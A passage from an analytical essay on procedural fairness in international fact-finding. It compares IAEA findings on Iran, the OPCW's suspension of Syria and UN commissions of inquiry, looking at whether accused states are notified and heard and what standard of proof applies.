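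*NGO Fact-Finding for IHL Enforcement*, an article on the laws of war, is more critical. It examines reports by Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch on Yemen, Ukraine and the 2014 Gaza war, and finds both organisations weak at establishing facts. It also finds a tension between their investigations and their political advocacy. The article appears on the website of NGO Monitor, a persistent opponent of both organisations, so its verdict warrants caution. But the tension is real, because under the Lund-London rules an organisation that campaigns on an issue also picks the investigators and judges whether they are biased.

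Defenders reply that the readers of a report enforce the rules by deciding whether to believe it. Weissbrodt and McCarthy (1981), in *Fact-Finding by International Nongovernmental Human Rights Organizations*, described NGOs as unofficial ombudsmen who work through reports, public statements, diplomacy and campaigns. An organisation with only those tools loses its influence if people stop trusting it. Courts sometimes refuse to take an NGO's word. In 2013 judges at the International Criminal Court postponed deciding whether to send Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, to trial, and criticised the prosecutor for relying heavily on NGO reports and press articles.

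Andenæs warns in his foreword to Bergsmo and Stahn that powerful states notice and exploit errors in human rights reports, and that one bad report can damage trust in international monitoring generally. He therefore wants higher standards, but he concedes that procedural demands could become heavy enough to paralyse an inquiry. To prevent this, he would keep most of them proportionate to the task.

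This reply partly answers the charge that voluntary rules are worthless, but it is less convincing as a defence of how they treat the accused state. Readers can see whether a report describes its methods, but they cannot check the confidential interviews behind its findings. A large government can pay lawyers and analysts to go through a report line by line, while a small or isolated one may never find the error that harmed it. Requiring investigators to let the state comment before publication, except where this would endanger witnesses, would help the small government most. It would take investigators some time, but it would not require a courtroom or the state's consent.

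## The case for leaving judgment to treaty members

On this third view, technical staff have less need of a court's procedure if they never declare that a state has broken the law. They report what they measured, what they saw and where they could not go, and the treaty's member governments decide whether those findings amount to a violation. The 1907 Hague rules divided the work in a similar way, but a modern treaty gives the decision to dozens of governments, many of which have no direct part in the dispute.

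The treaty and the vote give the accused state most of its protection, and a hearing adds comparatively little. The state has consented to the treaty, which limits inspectors from the start, and the organisation can declare a violation only if a majority of the governments voting agree. Under its agreement with the IAEA, Iran can also reject individual inspectors, even ones it has already accepted, which is more than OHCHR's model rules offer a government facing a UN commission.

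A state can abuse that right. In a note that the agency circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran said it had rejected certain inspectors in response to a political move by three European states. That reason is closer to retaliation than to a complaint of bias, although Iran also said it could not fully trust inspectors from those countries.

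### From inspector to Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board calls on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance that the Board "finds to have occurred". It must also report the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. As *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains, the Board can take these steps one after another or all together.

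The Statute separates fact-finding from judgment less cleanly than the third view would. It gives inspectors the job of "determining whether there is compliance", which is already a judgment. In recent practice the Director General has described failures and gaps, and the Board has decided whether to call them non-compliance. The Board seldom does so. *Diversion and non compliance* (2022) counts only six cases in the agency's history up to that year.

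### The June 2025 finding on Iran

The dispute began when inspectors visited undeclared sites in Iran in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles that Iran could not explain to their satisfaction. The Board adopted five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate. The last also asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

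IAEA staff concluded that three sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. Iran had not declared the nuclear material used there, and the staff could not tell whether some of it was still outside their monitoring. They also found no credible sign of a similar programme continuing, a point that the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* calls critical.

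Most of this is the kind of reporting that technical staff should do under the third view. But when Grossi addressed the Board for the IAEA on 9 June, he also said that Iran had acted contrary to its legal obligations when it stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities. Iran maintains that this notice was voluntary, so Grossi was taking a side on a disputed point of law before the Board had voted.

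Iran had sent its reply on 3 June, and the agency circulated it to every member state. Iran attributed the uranium particles to sabotage, objected to the use of Israeli intelligence and argued that the Board had closed the questions about its past programme in 2015. It also called the assessment unfair because some of the allegations were new to it. The Arms Control Association finds the argument about 2015 unconvincing because the decision that year did not excuse Iran from accounting for its nuclear material. On the day of the vote, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board that agency staff had already apologised at a briefing for one passage that he considered slanderous (*Statement by H.E Reza Najafi*, 2025).

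The Board voted on 12 June, less than two weeks after receiving the report. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution, 11 members abstained and two did not vote, according to the German broadcaster DW. That left 19 in favour, just over half of the Board.

In its resolution, also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. It added that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. It did not find that Iran had diverted any or was building a bomb. The Board dismissed Iran's explanations as not "technically credible" but did not mention the sabotage claim. Governments voting on a resolution don't have to explain why they rejected the main defence, as a court normally would, so the accused state may never learn which of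 its arguments they considered.

### Fifteen months between finding and referral

Before the vote, the Arms Control Association warned that Iran would see a censure during its talks with the United States as a provocation. Iran responded to the vote by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States also struck Iranian nuclear sites that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency under a law passed by its parliament. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

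The June resolution postponed the report to the Security Council, so the Board needed another resolution to send it. It passed two others in the meantime. The table combines DW's figures with those in JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025), the Board's own *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) and ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

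| Date of vote | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Found Iran non-compliant | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| November 2025 | Demanded information on uranium stocks and bombed sites | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| June 2026 | Repeated the finding but held back the report | 21 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

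The Board took about five months to make the referral after its previous finding against Iran, in September 2005, but 15 months this time. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which sponsored the September 2026 resolution, called the report a mandatory obligation that the Board had deferred to give Iran time to change course. Speaking for the same four governments, Farrey (2026), in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, credited the Board with "patience and prudence". It is hard to see how a duty can be mandatory if the Board may put it off for more than a year. In practice the Board used the referral as a bargaining tool. The delay benefited Iran by giving it far longer to put matters right than a UN commission would normally allow, but a state with fewer friends could not count on the same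 patience.

After the referral, Iran's foreign ministry denied any non-compliance and said the charge stemmed from the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks may explain why inspectors could not enter the bombed sites, but the original finding came before them. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) records a joint statement by Iran, Russia and China that the referral lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Russia and China can each veto new sanctions, so the referral was unlikely to produce any. The older UN sanctions had already come back into force in 2025.

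### How the chemical weapons body suspended Syria's rights

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gives its technical staff a larger role in assigning blame. Its Fact-Finding Mission in Syria determines whether someone used, or probably used, a chemical weapon. In 2018, the Conference of all member states ordered the staff to identify perpetrators, and a separate Investigation and Identification Team has done so since.

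In April 2020 this team reported on three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin bombs on two days and a chlorine cylinder on a hospital in between. OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) describes the stages in which the members then took over. In July 2020 the Executive Council, a smaller body of elected members, gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and any remaining weapons, and to resolve the gaps in its original declaration. The Director-General reported in October that Syria had done none of this.

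On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the OPCW. Syria remained a member and kept all its obligations. According to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021), no member had lost such rights since the organisation began work in 1997.

DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* reported that 87 states voted in favour, 15 voted against and 34 abstained, which met the required two-thirds majority. The motion reached two-thirds only because abstentions did not count, as the 87 were 64% of the 136 states taking part. They were 45% of the OPCW's 193 members, so a suspension can pass without the support of most members, although opponents can block one if enough of them attend and vote against it.

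The Russian Federation (2022) called the suspension "a black day" for the organisation in its explanation of vote. Russia later complained at the United Nations that Western states had abandoned a long practice of deciding by consensus. But a strict consensus rule would have let Syria, or Russia on its behalf, block the suspension. The European Union defended the vote as a message against impunity (EU Neighbours South, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2021).

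A later discovery supported the Conference's conclusion that Syria had not declared all its weapons, though it doesn't prove who bombed Ltamenah. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in 2024, its successor opened undeclared sites to inspectors. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had been found there, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

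The members also relaxed their conditions for ending the suspension. In 2021 they had required Syria to complete every measure on the Council's list. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Council decide in light of "any progress made", and declared that this set no precedent. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, and on the same day approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stockpile. It was probably sensible to reward a new government for cooperating, but a state cannot rely on either version of the test to know what it must do to regain its rights.

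### Whether votes follow evidence or alliances

The voting in both cases appears to have largely followed alliances. Russia and China opposed the findings against Iran and the suspension of Syria, Iran voted to protect Syria, and the United States, Britain and France backed action both times. The United States co-sponsored the resolution to refer Iran to the Security Council even though, by September 2026, it had been at war with Iran for more than six months, a conflict of interest that would require a judge to withdraw from a case.

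Alliances are only part of the explanation, however. Between November 2025 and September 2026, votes in favor on Iran rose from 19 to 23 as Iran kept excluding inspectors from the bombed sites, while Russia, China and Niger remained the only opponents. The extra votes may reflect the evidence, diplomatic pressure, or both. Alliances seem to matter most after the finding. Russia and China could not stop the Board from finding Iran non-compliant, but they could stop the Security Council from doing much about it. A state with no permanent member on its side faces sanctions as well as the finding.

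Under some treaties, independent experts judge compliance first. The Aarhus Convention, which covers public access to environmental information and decisions, has a committee of nine experts who serve in their personal capacity. Members of the public can bring cases to it, and had brought 183 by the time Revill, Katz and colleagues examined it for the UN's disarmament research institute in *Tools for Compliance and Enforcement from Beyond WMD Regimes* (2021). Revill and colleagues judge the arrangement largely effective. But governments make the final decision, and by long practice they endorse the committee's findings by consensus, so a single government, perhaps the accused one, could hold up a finding. A dispute over access to a planning file also threatens a government much less than an accusation about nuclear weapons. Revill and colleagues doubt that states would defer to an international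 body when key national interests are at stake, and note that states have mostly settled sensitive weapons disputes politically.

Defenders of the third view also argue that only states can carry the consequences of a finding. Countries that impose sanctions lose trade, and inspectors have no power to enforce anything. If experts declared a violation and no government acted, other states might conclude that breaking the treaty was safe. This is a good reason to let governments decide how to respond to a violation, but a weaker reason to let them decide whether it happened. The OPCW partly separates the two questions, since its staff decide who used a chemical weapon and its members decide how to respond.

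Leaving the verdict to governments has also done little to protect inspectors' access. Iran blamed Grossi and his staff for the assessment and suspended cooperation with the IAEA, even though the agency's Board of Governors had made the finding. Syria was already refusing to cooperate with the OPCW's identification team before any vote on Syria's rights.

A vote can restrain governments that want to punish a state on weak evidence, because they have to persuade others to join them. It is less useful against factual mistakes. Few members can check an inspector's report for themselves, and those with the satellites and intelligence services to do so may be the accusers. The other governments will probably approve a mistaken finding unless they receive the accused state's answer in time and take it seriously.

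## Must the accused state be notified and heard before publication?

An accused state can correct a mistake before publication only if it knows what the investigators plan to report and they read its reply. People who say that a state has a right to be heard may mean that the fact-finding body has any of four duties: to tell the state that it is investigating, to set out the specific allegations (such as which unit fired on which house), to show the state its draft findings, or to consider the state's reply and publish it. A body can perform one of these duties and neglect the rest, so a government can receive many letters from a commission without learning what its report will say.

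### Who would impose each duty

Notice of the investigation itself is the least controversial kind of notice. Haim Cohn wanted states to receive it before the decision to investigate, the Lund-London Guidelines recommend it before an NGO's visit, and treaty inspectors must give it to gain entry. A UN commission begins with a public vote, but the resolution may be vague. OHCHR advises commissions to define the period, places, subjects and actors they will examine in their terms of reference, yet its model rules let each commission decide whether to publish those terms. A government may therefore know about an inquiry without knowing its scope, such as whether it covers the country's prisons.

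Supporters of court-like protections also require notice of the allegations, because a state cannot respond to allegations it doesn't know about. Supporters of lighter rules think investigators should usually ask for the government's side, but as good method rather than as the government's right. Where a treaty's member states make the judgment, inspectors have a practical reason to disclose their concerns, because they can seldom explain a finding such as a stray uranium particle without asking the state where it came from.

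Only the court-like view firmly requires investigators to show the accused state a draft. Cohn and the Belgrade rules called for this, while paragraph 61 of the Lund-London Guidelines leaves it to each NGO's existing practice. If governments will vote on a finding, the accused state needs the inspectors' report before the vote, and seeing a draft matters less.

The duty to consider the reply is the hardest to enforce. According to OHCHR, commissions usually include a government's responses in the relevant parts of the report, but the commission on the 2011 war in Libya printed its correspondence from NATO, whose bombing it had examined, as the first annex. Readers can check whether a commission printed a reply, but printing it does not prove that the commission considered it. Investigators prove they considered a reply by explaining why it did or did not change a finding, which the court-like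 view would require. The lighter rules require less, and under the third view the duty passes to the governments that vote. Those governments can leave a state's main defence unanswered, as the IAEA's Board did in 2025.

### Five inquiries compared

| Inquiry and accused state | What the state received before the report | Time available | What it answered | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, 2009 (Israel) | Lists of questions | Part of a five-month inquiry | Nothing | Nothing at the time, but the chair revised his view in 2011 |
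| Georgia, 2009 (Georgia and Russia) | Questionnaires | Part of a ten-month inquiry | Detailed written replies | The mission published the replies |
| Arms embargo on Congo, 2012 (Rwanda) | Disputed | Disputed | A rebuttal after publication | The experts kept their findings |
| North Korea, 2014 | The findings and a letter to its leader | About four weeks | A blanket rejection | Nothing |
| Palestinian children, 2026 (Israel) | A draft of over 100 pages | Ten days, by Israel's account | A public rebuttal on the day of release | Nothing, since the report was already out |

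The EU's Georgia inquiry did the most to obtain both sides' accounts. After the war of August 2008, the EU appointed the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini to establish how it had begun. Her mission sent questionnaires to Georgia, Russia and the separatist authorities in South Ossetia and Abkhazia. It devoted the last of its report's three volumes to their answers, so readers could compare them with the findings. The mission concluded that Georgia had started the war by shelling the South Ossetian capital, without legal justification, and that Russia's response had gone far beyond reasonable defence. It found too little evidence for Georgia's main claim, that a large Russian force had already invaded, and rejected Russia's main claim, that Georgia had committed genocide.

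North Korea rejected the UN commission of inquiry from the beginning, refused it access and ignored an invitation to take part in its public hearings. The commission still sent the government its findings before publication and asked for factual corrections. Its chair, Michael Kirby, also wrote to Kim Jong Un on 20 January 2014, four weeks before the report came out, to warn him that he might be personally accountable.

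North Korea offered no useful corrections in that time. Months later it attacked the account of Shin Dong-hyuk, a well-known prison camp survivor, and in January 2015 he admitted that parts of his story were wrong. Shin had testified in public in 2013, so the government could have challenged him sooner without seeing confidential evidence or a draft. His admission gave North Korea a real error to publicise but did little damage to the main findings of the commission, which had relied on more than 80 public witnesses and some 240 confidential interviews.

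UN sanctions panels do more of their work by letter than commissions of inquiry do. A panel that finds a rifle in an embargoed country may send the serial number to the manufacturing country's government and ask who bought it. Panels commonly state that they try to let the parties they cite respond by a set deadline, "where appropriate and possible". A Security Council working group had recommended offering this kind of opportunity in 2006. The qualification gives a panel wide discretion, which it may use when it is short of time or worried about a source. But many panels have had their mandates renewed annually, so they can return to an unanswered question in the next report, whereas a commission of inquiry has usually disbanded by then.

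In June 2012 the experts monitoring the arms embargo on the Democratic Republic of the Congo accused Rwandan officials of backing the M23 rebels. Rwanda complained that the experts had not given it a chance to respond before publication, while the experts said officials had not taken an earlier opportunity to discuss the matter. After Rwanda published a long rebuttal, the experts met its officials, considered the rebuttal and said they saw no reason to change any substantive finding. By then several donors had suspended or delayed aid. A state's reply after publication can still improve the next report, but it may come too late to prevent consequences such as the suspension of aid.

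### Goldstone's second thoughts

The 2009 Gaza mission, led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone, is the best-known case of a chair wishing he had heard more from the accused state. Israel refused to cooperate despite the widened mandate, and the mission entered Gaza through Egypt. Before completing its findings, the mission sent lists of questions to Israel, the Palestinian Authority and the authorities in Gaza, but only the two Palestinian authorities answered.

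The mission found evidence of war crimes by both Israel and Palestinian armed groups. Its gravest finding against Israel was that the state had designed its campaign partly to punish and terrorise civilians. Outsiders can document damage and interview survivors, but the best evidence of an army's intent is usually in its own records.

In April 2011 Goldstone wrote in the Washington Post that the report would have been different had he known in 2009 what he had since learned. He thought Israel's military investigations indicated that it had not targeted civilians as a matter of policy. His main example was the shelling of a house where members of the al-Samouni family were sheltering, which apparently happened because a commander misread a drone image. He regretted that the mission had lacked such evidence, which he thought would probably have influenced its findings on intent.

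The other three members, Hina Jilani, Christine Chinkin and Desmond Travers, publicly disagreed with Goldstone's article and said that nothing of substance had emerged to change the report. The article did not amend the report, and no procedure existed for deciding who was right. OHCHR now advises former commissioners to agree on any substantive point before they speak to the media, and to make clear that they speak as individuals.

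Goldstone's article is weak evidence that the finding about policy was wrong. UN experts who followed up the report noted that Israel had looked into some 400 allegations, but they saw no indication that it had investigated those who planned and ordered the campaign. One commander's mistake could explain the al-Samouni deaths without settling what his superiors intended. Showing Israel a draft might not have helped, since its explanation of the shelling emerged from investigations that continued after the report. But the mission could have said more plainly that its conclusions about intent depended on evidence Israel had not supplied.

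### Israel's ten days in 2026

Israel has also refused to cooperate with the UN's Commission of Inquiry on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel, which the Human Rights Council created in 2021. The commission's *Report of the Commission of Inquiry on killings* (2026), dated 8 May, examines attacks by settlers and Palestinian armed groups. It records one request to Israel for information and access. It also records a request to the State of Palestine, which submitted information and "comments on the report". The State of Palestine must therefore have seen some version of the report, but the commission's account of its methods mentions no offer of a draft to Israel.

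The UN Commission of Inquiry's report on Palestinian children, *The essence of childhood has been destroyed* (23 June 2026), records 13 requests to Israel for information or access since October 2023. Israel did not respond. The commission also sent five requests to Palestinian authorities, who supplied information.

Singh (2026), in *The weaponisation of the UN*, a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, objected that the Commission had given Israel ten days to answer the hundred-page draft of the children's report, which covered three years of war. The claim matches the Israeli government's published response, *Not worth mentioning by the HRC* (2026), which gives 1 June as the date Israel received the draft. Singh's article appeared two weeks after that response and repeats several of its other arguments, so it does not independently confirm the deadline. The ten-day figure therefore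 rests on Israel's account, though Israel would have little to gain by inventing a date that the Commission could easily disprove.

If the account is right, the Commission notified Israel of the allegations and showed it the draft, but did not give it enough time to respond properly. The draft covered dozens of incidents, and the army would have had to trace units, orders and video for each one. A reply sent on the last permitted day would have reached the commissioners a week before the finished report's date. One commissioner said at the launch that they had worked on the report for almost two years (UNOG Newsroom, *HRC Press Conference*, 2026). A body that spends two years on an inquiry can usually allow a month for the reply, especially when it plans to accuse a state of genocide and ask other governments to stop sending it arms.

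More time might have changed little in this case. Israel called the deadline inconsistent with professional integrity, but it also said that on principle it would not engage with the Commission at all. The Jerusalem Post's *UN commission alleges genocide, war crimes against Palestinian children in Gaza* reported that Israel's mission in Geneva instead circulated a rebuttal on 23 June. Much of the 18-page response concerns the commissioners' alleged bias and the conduct of Hamas.

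Parts of Israel's response are the kind of comment a draft should elicit. Israel alleged that the Commission had cited a general medical journal as though a doctor in Gaza were discussing a particular patient. Anyone with the journal could check this quickly, and the Commission could correct the report if Israel was right. The response also discussed the death of a two-year-old girl in the West Bank. According to Israel, soldiers looking for armed men fired at a house after no one answered their announcement. Israel said that the soldiers did not know civilians were inside and that military police were investigating.

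At the launch that day, the Commission's chair, Srinivasan Muralidhar, said that Israel's response did not identify which incidents it had investigated, and he appealed to Israel to share the results. The response did identify the girl's death as under investigation, although it gave no outcome. Both sides lost by exchanging their arguments in public on the day of publication. If Israel had answered the commissioners earlier, they could have followed up the case and considered Israel's version before the accusation reached the press.

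### When the state refuses to answer

A state that refuses to take part in an inquiry gives up less than investigators sometimes assume. If a commission asks a clear question and allows reasonable time to answer, a government that ignores it cannot fairly complain later that it was not asked. But a state that ignores an early request for documents has not yet decided whether to comment on a draft written months later. It may reject the inquiry as a whole and still want to correct a date, a map or the name of a unit once it sees the draft.

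Commissions that withhold advance copies from uncooperative governments treat the draft as a reward for cooperation. This is a poor policy because victims and other governments also rely on the report being right. The North Korea commission did better by sending its findings to a government that had rejected the inquiry from the start. Investigators only need to withhold a draft if they have a specific reason to expect the government to use it to hunt for witnesses.

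Courts and human rights bodies offer some guidance on the harder question of what investigators may conclude from a state's silence. When a state fails to appear before the International Court of Justice, Article 53 of the Court's Statute still requires the judges to satisfy themselves that the claim is well founded in fact and law. By contrast, the rules of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights require it to presume that the facts alleged in a complaint are true if the government had the complaint and did not respond in time, unless other evidence points to a different conclusion.

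Both rules apply to states that accepted the procedure in advance and received the specific allegations. A commission that has sent only a general request for information has less reason to presume anything, because the government may not know which facts are in dispute. The Court's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment is more useful to such a commission. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court held that Albania's control of its territory did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines, but that Britain could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled access to direct proof.

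In an inquiry, this would let investigators give more weight to consistent outside evidence when only the accused state could rebut that evidence and has declined to. Silence would not make up for a lack of outside evidence. It is a particularly poor guide to intent, since a government may say nothing because it is guilty, because it objects to the inquiry on principle, or because it wants to protect military secrets.

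The commissioners' remarks in June 2026 illustrate the difference. Muralidhar said that if Israel had investigated the incidents, the Commission did not know the outcome. Israel's silence could establish no more than that. Chris Sidoti spoke of a culture in which soldiers felt free to act "with total impunity" (UNOG Newsroom's transcript). Israel's failure to answer letters could not have proved this, though he may have had other evidence, such as the videos soldiers had posted of their own conduct.

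### Does a hearing make states accept the findings?

The five inquiries give little support to the hope, often held by supporters of a hearing, that a state will accept a finding more readily if it has been heard. Russia and Georgia both took part in the EU inquiry, and each then claimed that the report vindicated it. Rwanda rejected the experts' findings both before and after they considered its rebuttal. Israel's response to the Commission has barely varied. When the commissioners accused it of extermination in the West Bank in October 2026, Israel called the report a misinformation campaign, according to The Korea Times' *UN probe accuses Israel of 'extermination' in West Bank* (2026).

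Some states have accepted findings, but usually after agreeing to the inquiry. Russia paid compensation after the Dogger Bank inquiry. Timor-Leste's government asked the UN to investigate the country's 2006 violence, and the commission submitted its report to the national parliament. OHCHR calls the follow-up highly successful. A UN-supported team had completed 335 criminal investigations by December 2012. A government willing to invite investigators is probably more willing to act on their report, so these cases cannot show that being heard led the states to accept the findings.

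Becker and Nouwen (2019), in *International commissions of inquiry: What difference do they make?*, observe that scholars know relatively little about the concrete effects of past inquiries. They propose possible effects to test, many of them in opposing pairs. For example, an inquiry may foster a shared account of events or harden rival ones, and it may inspire further action or replace it. The Georgia inquiry seems to have hardened rival accounts even though it heard all sides.

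A proper test would have to separate the four duties, because sending a state a questionnaire gives it a different hearing from sending it a full draft. For each inquiry, researchers could record what the body sent, how many days it allowed, whether the state had consented, how serious the charge was and whether the state had powerful allies. The UN's inquiries alone would supply well over 50 cases. Researchers would also need a measure of acceptance that does not rely on press statements, such as whether the state prosecuted anyone, paid compensation or changed an order. Israel, for instance, denounced the Goldstone report while its army examined hundreds of allegations.

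Researchers could more easily find out whether replies make reports more accurate. They could compare each draft with the state's comments and the published text, and count the errors corrected in response. OHCHR's filing system has a place for confidential working drafts, and the UN automatically declassifies confidential papers after 20 years, although readers must still request them. If the Gaza mission's drafts were kept and classified as confidential, they could become available in about 2029.

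Sanctions panels could produce stronger evidence sooner on the effects of giving accused parties more time to respond. A panel that writes to many governments and companies each year could randomly assign comparable cases to its normal deadline or to one two weeks longer, then compare the replies, the corrections and what the accused parties did after publication. If the longer deadline led to more corrections but no more acceptance, investigators would still have a good reason to allow it, but they could no longer promise that a fair hearing will persuade the state to accept the findings.

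## How strong must the proof be?

After hearing the accused state, a fact-finding body must decide how sure it needs to be before publishing a finding. Lawyers call this level of certainty the standard of proof. A higher standard reduces the risk of accusing an innocent government but increases the risk of clearing a guilty one. Five standards are the most common.

| Standard | What investigators need | Typical use | Percentage often attached |
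|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific information that points to a violation, though other explanations remain open | Opening an investigation | About 30% |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Reliable, consistent information that would lead a reasonable person to believe it happened | UN commissions of inquiry | 40–50%, but disputed |
| Balance of probabilities | Evidence that a violation is more likely than not | Ordinary civil cases | Over 50% |
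| Clear and convincing evidence | Evidence that a violation is much more likely than not | Serious allegations outside criminal law | About 75% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Evidence that leaves no other reasonable explanation | Criminal convictions | 90% or more |

The percentages are a convention. Only the balance of probabilities has a number built into its meaning, and lawyers who attach figures to the other standards disagree about them. It is unclear where the Lund-London Guidelines' "reasonable satisfaction" ranks among these standards.

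The phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" causes the most confusion. At the International Criminal Court, judges need reasonable grounds to issue an arrest warrant, substantial grounds to send a case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. Lawyers there generally equate reasonable grounds with reasonable suspicion, a probability well below 50%. But someone who believes that a massacre happened normally thinks it more likely than not. An accused state could therefore read the phrase in a UN report as meaning a probability of 30% or 60%.

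### What missions have used

The Geneva Academy's study of standards of proof compared the standards applied in the published reports of past missions. It found no uniform practice. Many missions had not stated a standard, and the others had described theirs in different words. However, the study found a tendency to treat the balance of probabilities as the minimum for finding a violation. Because it relied on published reports, it could show what commissioners announced but not how they weighed the evidence in private. A follow-up by Wilkinson (2014), in *Finding the Facts*, drew on extensive interviews with practitioners about the difficulties they had faced.

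OHCHR has since said that most commissions adopt "reasonable grounds to believe", which is a lower standard on most readings. Practice may have changed, or commissioners may have used different labels for much the same degree of confidence. The UN's Syria commission applied "reasonable suspicion" in its first report, in 2011, and later moved to "reasonable grounds". A government comparing two of the commission's reports would need to notice this change before concluding that the evidence against it had grown.

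Diplomats, academics and officials at a 2011 conference in Geneva thought commissions should start from the balance of probabilities and leave the criminal standard to courts, according to the conference brief, Academic Platform Switzerland UN's *The UN Human Rights Council*. Several favoured a sliding scale, with "overwhelming probability" at the top. A commission that wanted to name individuals publicly would need clear and convincing evidence.

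The brief also suggests that a commission with little time may have to accept a lower standard. This is hard on the accused state, which usually did not set the deadline. The commission could instead keep its standard and make fewer findings. For example, it might find that soldiers shot civilians at a market but leave open who gave the order.

### Grading the evidence on chemical attacks in Syria

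Two bodies have attributed chemical attacks in Syria, and they expressed their certainty differently. The first was the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the Security Council created in 2015 and the UN ran with the OPCW. Its three grades of evidence were "sufficient" (credible and reliable enough to support a finding), "substantial" (very solid) and "overwhelming" (highly convincing).

In August 2016 the Mechanism found "sufficient" information, the lowest grade on its scale, to blame Syrian government forces for chlorine attacks on Talmenes and Sarmin, and the Islamic State group for a mustard gas attack on Marea. It left other cases open because the evidence was thin or contradictory. In October 2017 it declared itself "confident" that Syria had released sarin at Khan Shaykhun. That word was not on its scale, so readers could not tell whether it considered the evidence substantial or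 overwhelming. Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate soon afterwards.

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which took up attribution, uses a single standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe." After Ltamenah, it investigated the attack on Douma, and in 2023 it found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders, killing 43 people. The team also examined claims that someone had staged the scene and found no concrete evidence for them.

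A single standard is easier to apply consistently, but it doesn't show how far the evidence exceeded it. The Douma evidence may have been far stronger than required, and a reader who sees only "reasonable grounds" can't tell. Grades give governments more information when they decide how to respond, provided that investigators define the grades and keep to them. The definitions need care because similar labels can mean different things. The UN-sponsored Truth Commission for El Salvador, which used the same three words in 1993, called evidence "sufficient" when more of it supported a finding than contradicted it, whereas the Syria Mechanism's definition did not mention contrary evidence.

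### Do graver charges need more proof?

The experts in Geneva could not agree on whether a commission should require more proof of torture than of a lesser violation. Some thought a serious charge needed a higher standard, while others thought its seriousness justified a lower one. The group saw merit in both arguments.

Defenders of the low standard see a commission's report as the start of a process. They argue that, with its limited powers, a commission could seldom warn of genocide if it first had to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar followed this approach in 2018, when it said it had enough information to warrant investigating and prosecuting senior generals for genocide and left a competent court to decide whether they were guilty.

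Critics reply that few readers notice the difference. Newspapers will report that the UN has found genocide, and a government deciding whether to suspend arms sales is unlikely to wait eight years for a court. Commissions often encourage this reading by recommending action against the state as well as further investigation. The critics are right about how people read these reports, but a higher standard of proof is only one remedy. A commission could also phrase its finding as a call for investigation, as the Myanmar mission did.

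Commissions sometimes make the confusion worse by mixing standards. In a September 2025 report, the UN commission on the Occupied Palestinian Territory and Israel accused Israel of genocide in Gaza. The commission said it would apply its usual standard of "reasonable grounds to conclude". It later described some of its evidence as "fully conclusive", the wording the International Court of Justice uses for a much higher standard, and called genocidal intent the only reasonable inference. If the commission applied the higher standard only to intent, it should have explained why. Israel could not tell from the report which standard it needed to contest.

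### How the International Court of Justice weighs inquiry reports

The International Court of Justice has long required more certainty for graver charges. In the Corfu Channel case, it refused to find that Albania had connived with Yugoslavia to lay the mines, because the evidence was not certain enough for such a charge. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, it required evidence that was "fully conclusive". Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and governments seldom write it down. The judges would infer that intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference was reasonable.

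Martin (2026) notes in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that Bosnia met this standard only for the Srebrenica massacre, and that Croatia, in a later case, did not meet it at all. In both cases the Court could draw on the judgments of the Yugoslavia tribunal, whose judges had tested much of the evidence at criminal trials.

The weight the Court gives other reports depends partly on how they were produced. In the Bosnia case it considered whether the source was neutral, what process led to the report, and whether the report recorded admissions or undisputed facts. Two years earlier, in Congo's case against Uganda, it had paid special attention to a Ugandan judicial inquiry under Justice David Porter, because experienced judges had questioned people directly involved. Commissions that want judges to rely on their work later therefore have a practical reason to adopt some court-like protections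 and test the evidence as carefully as they can.

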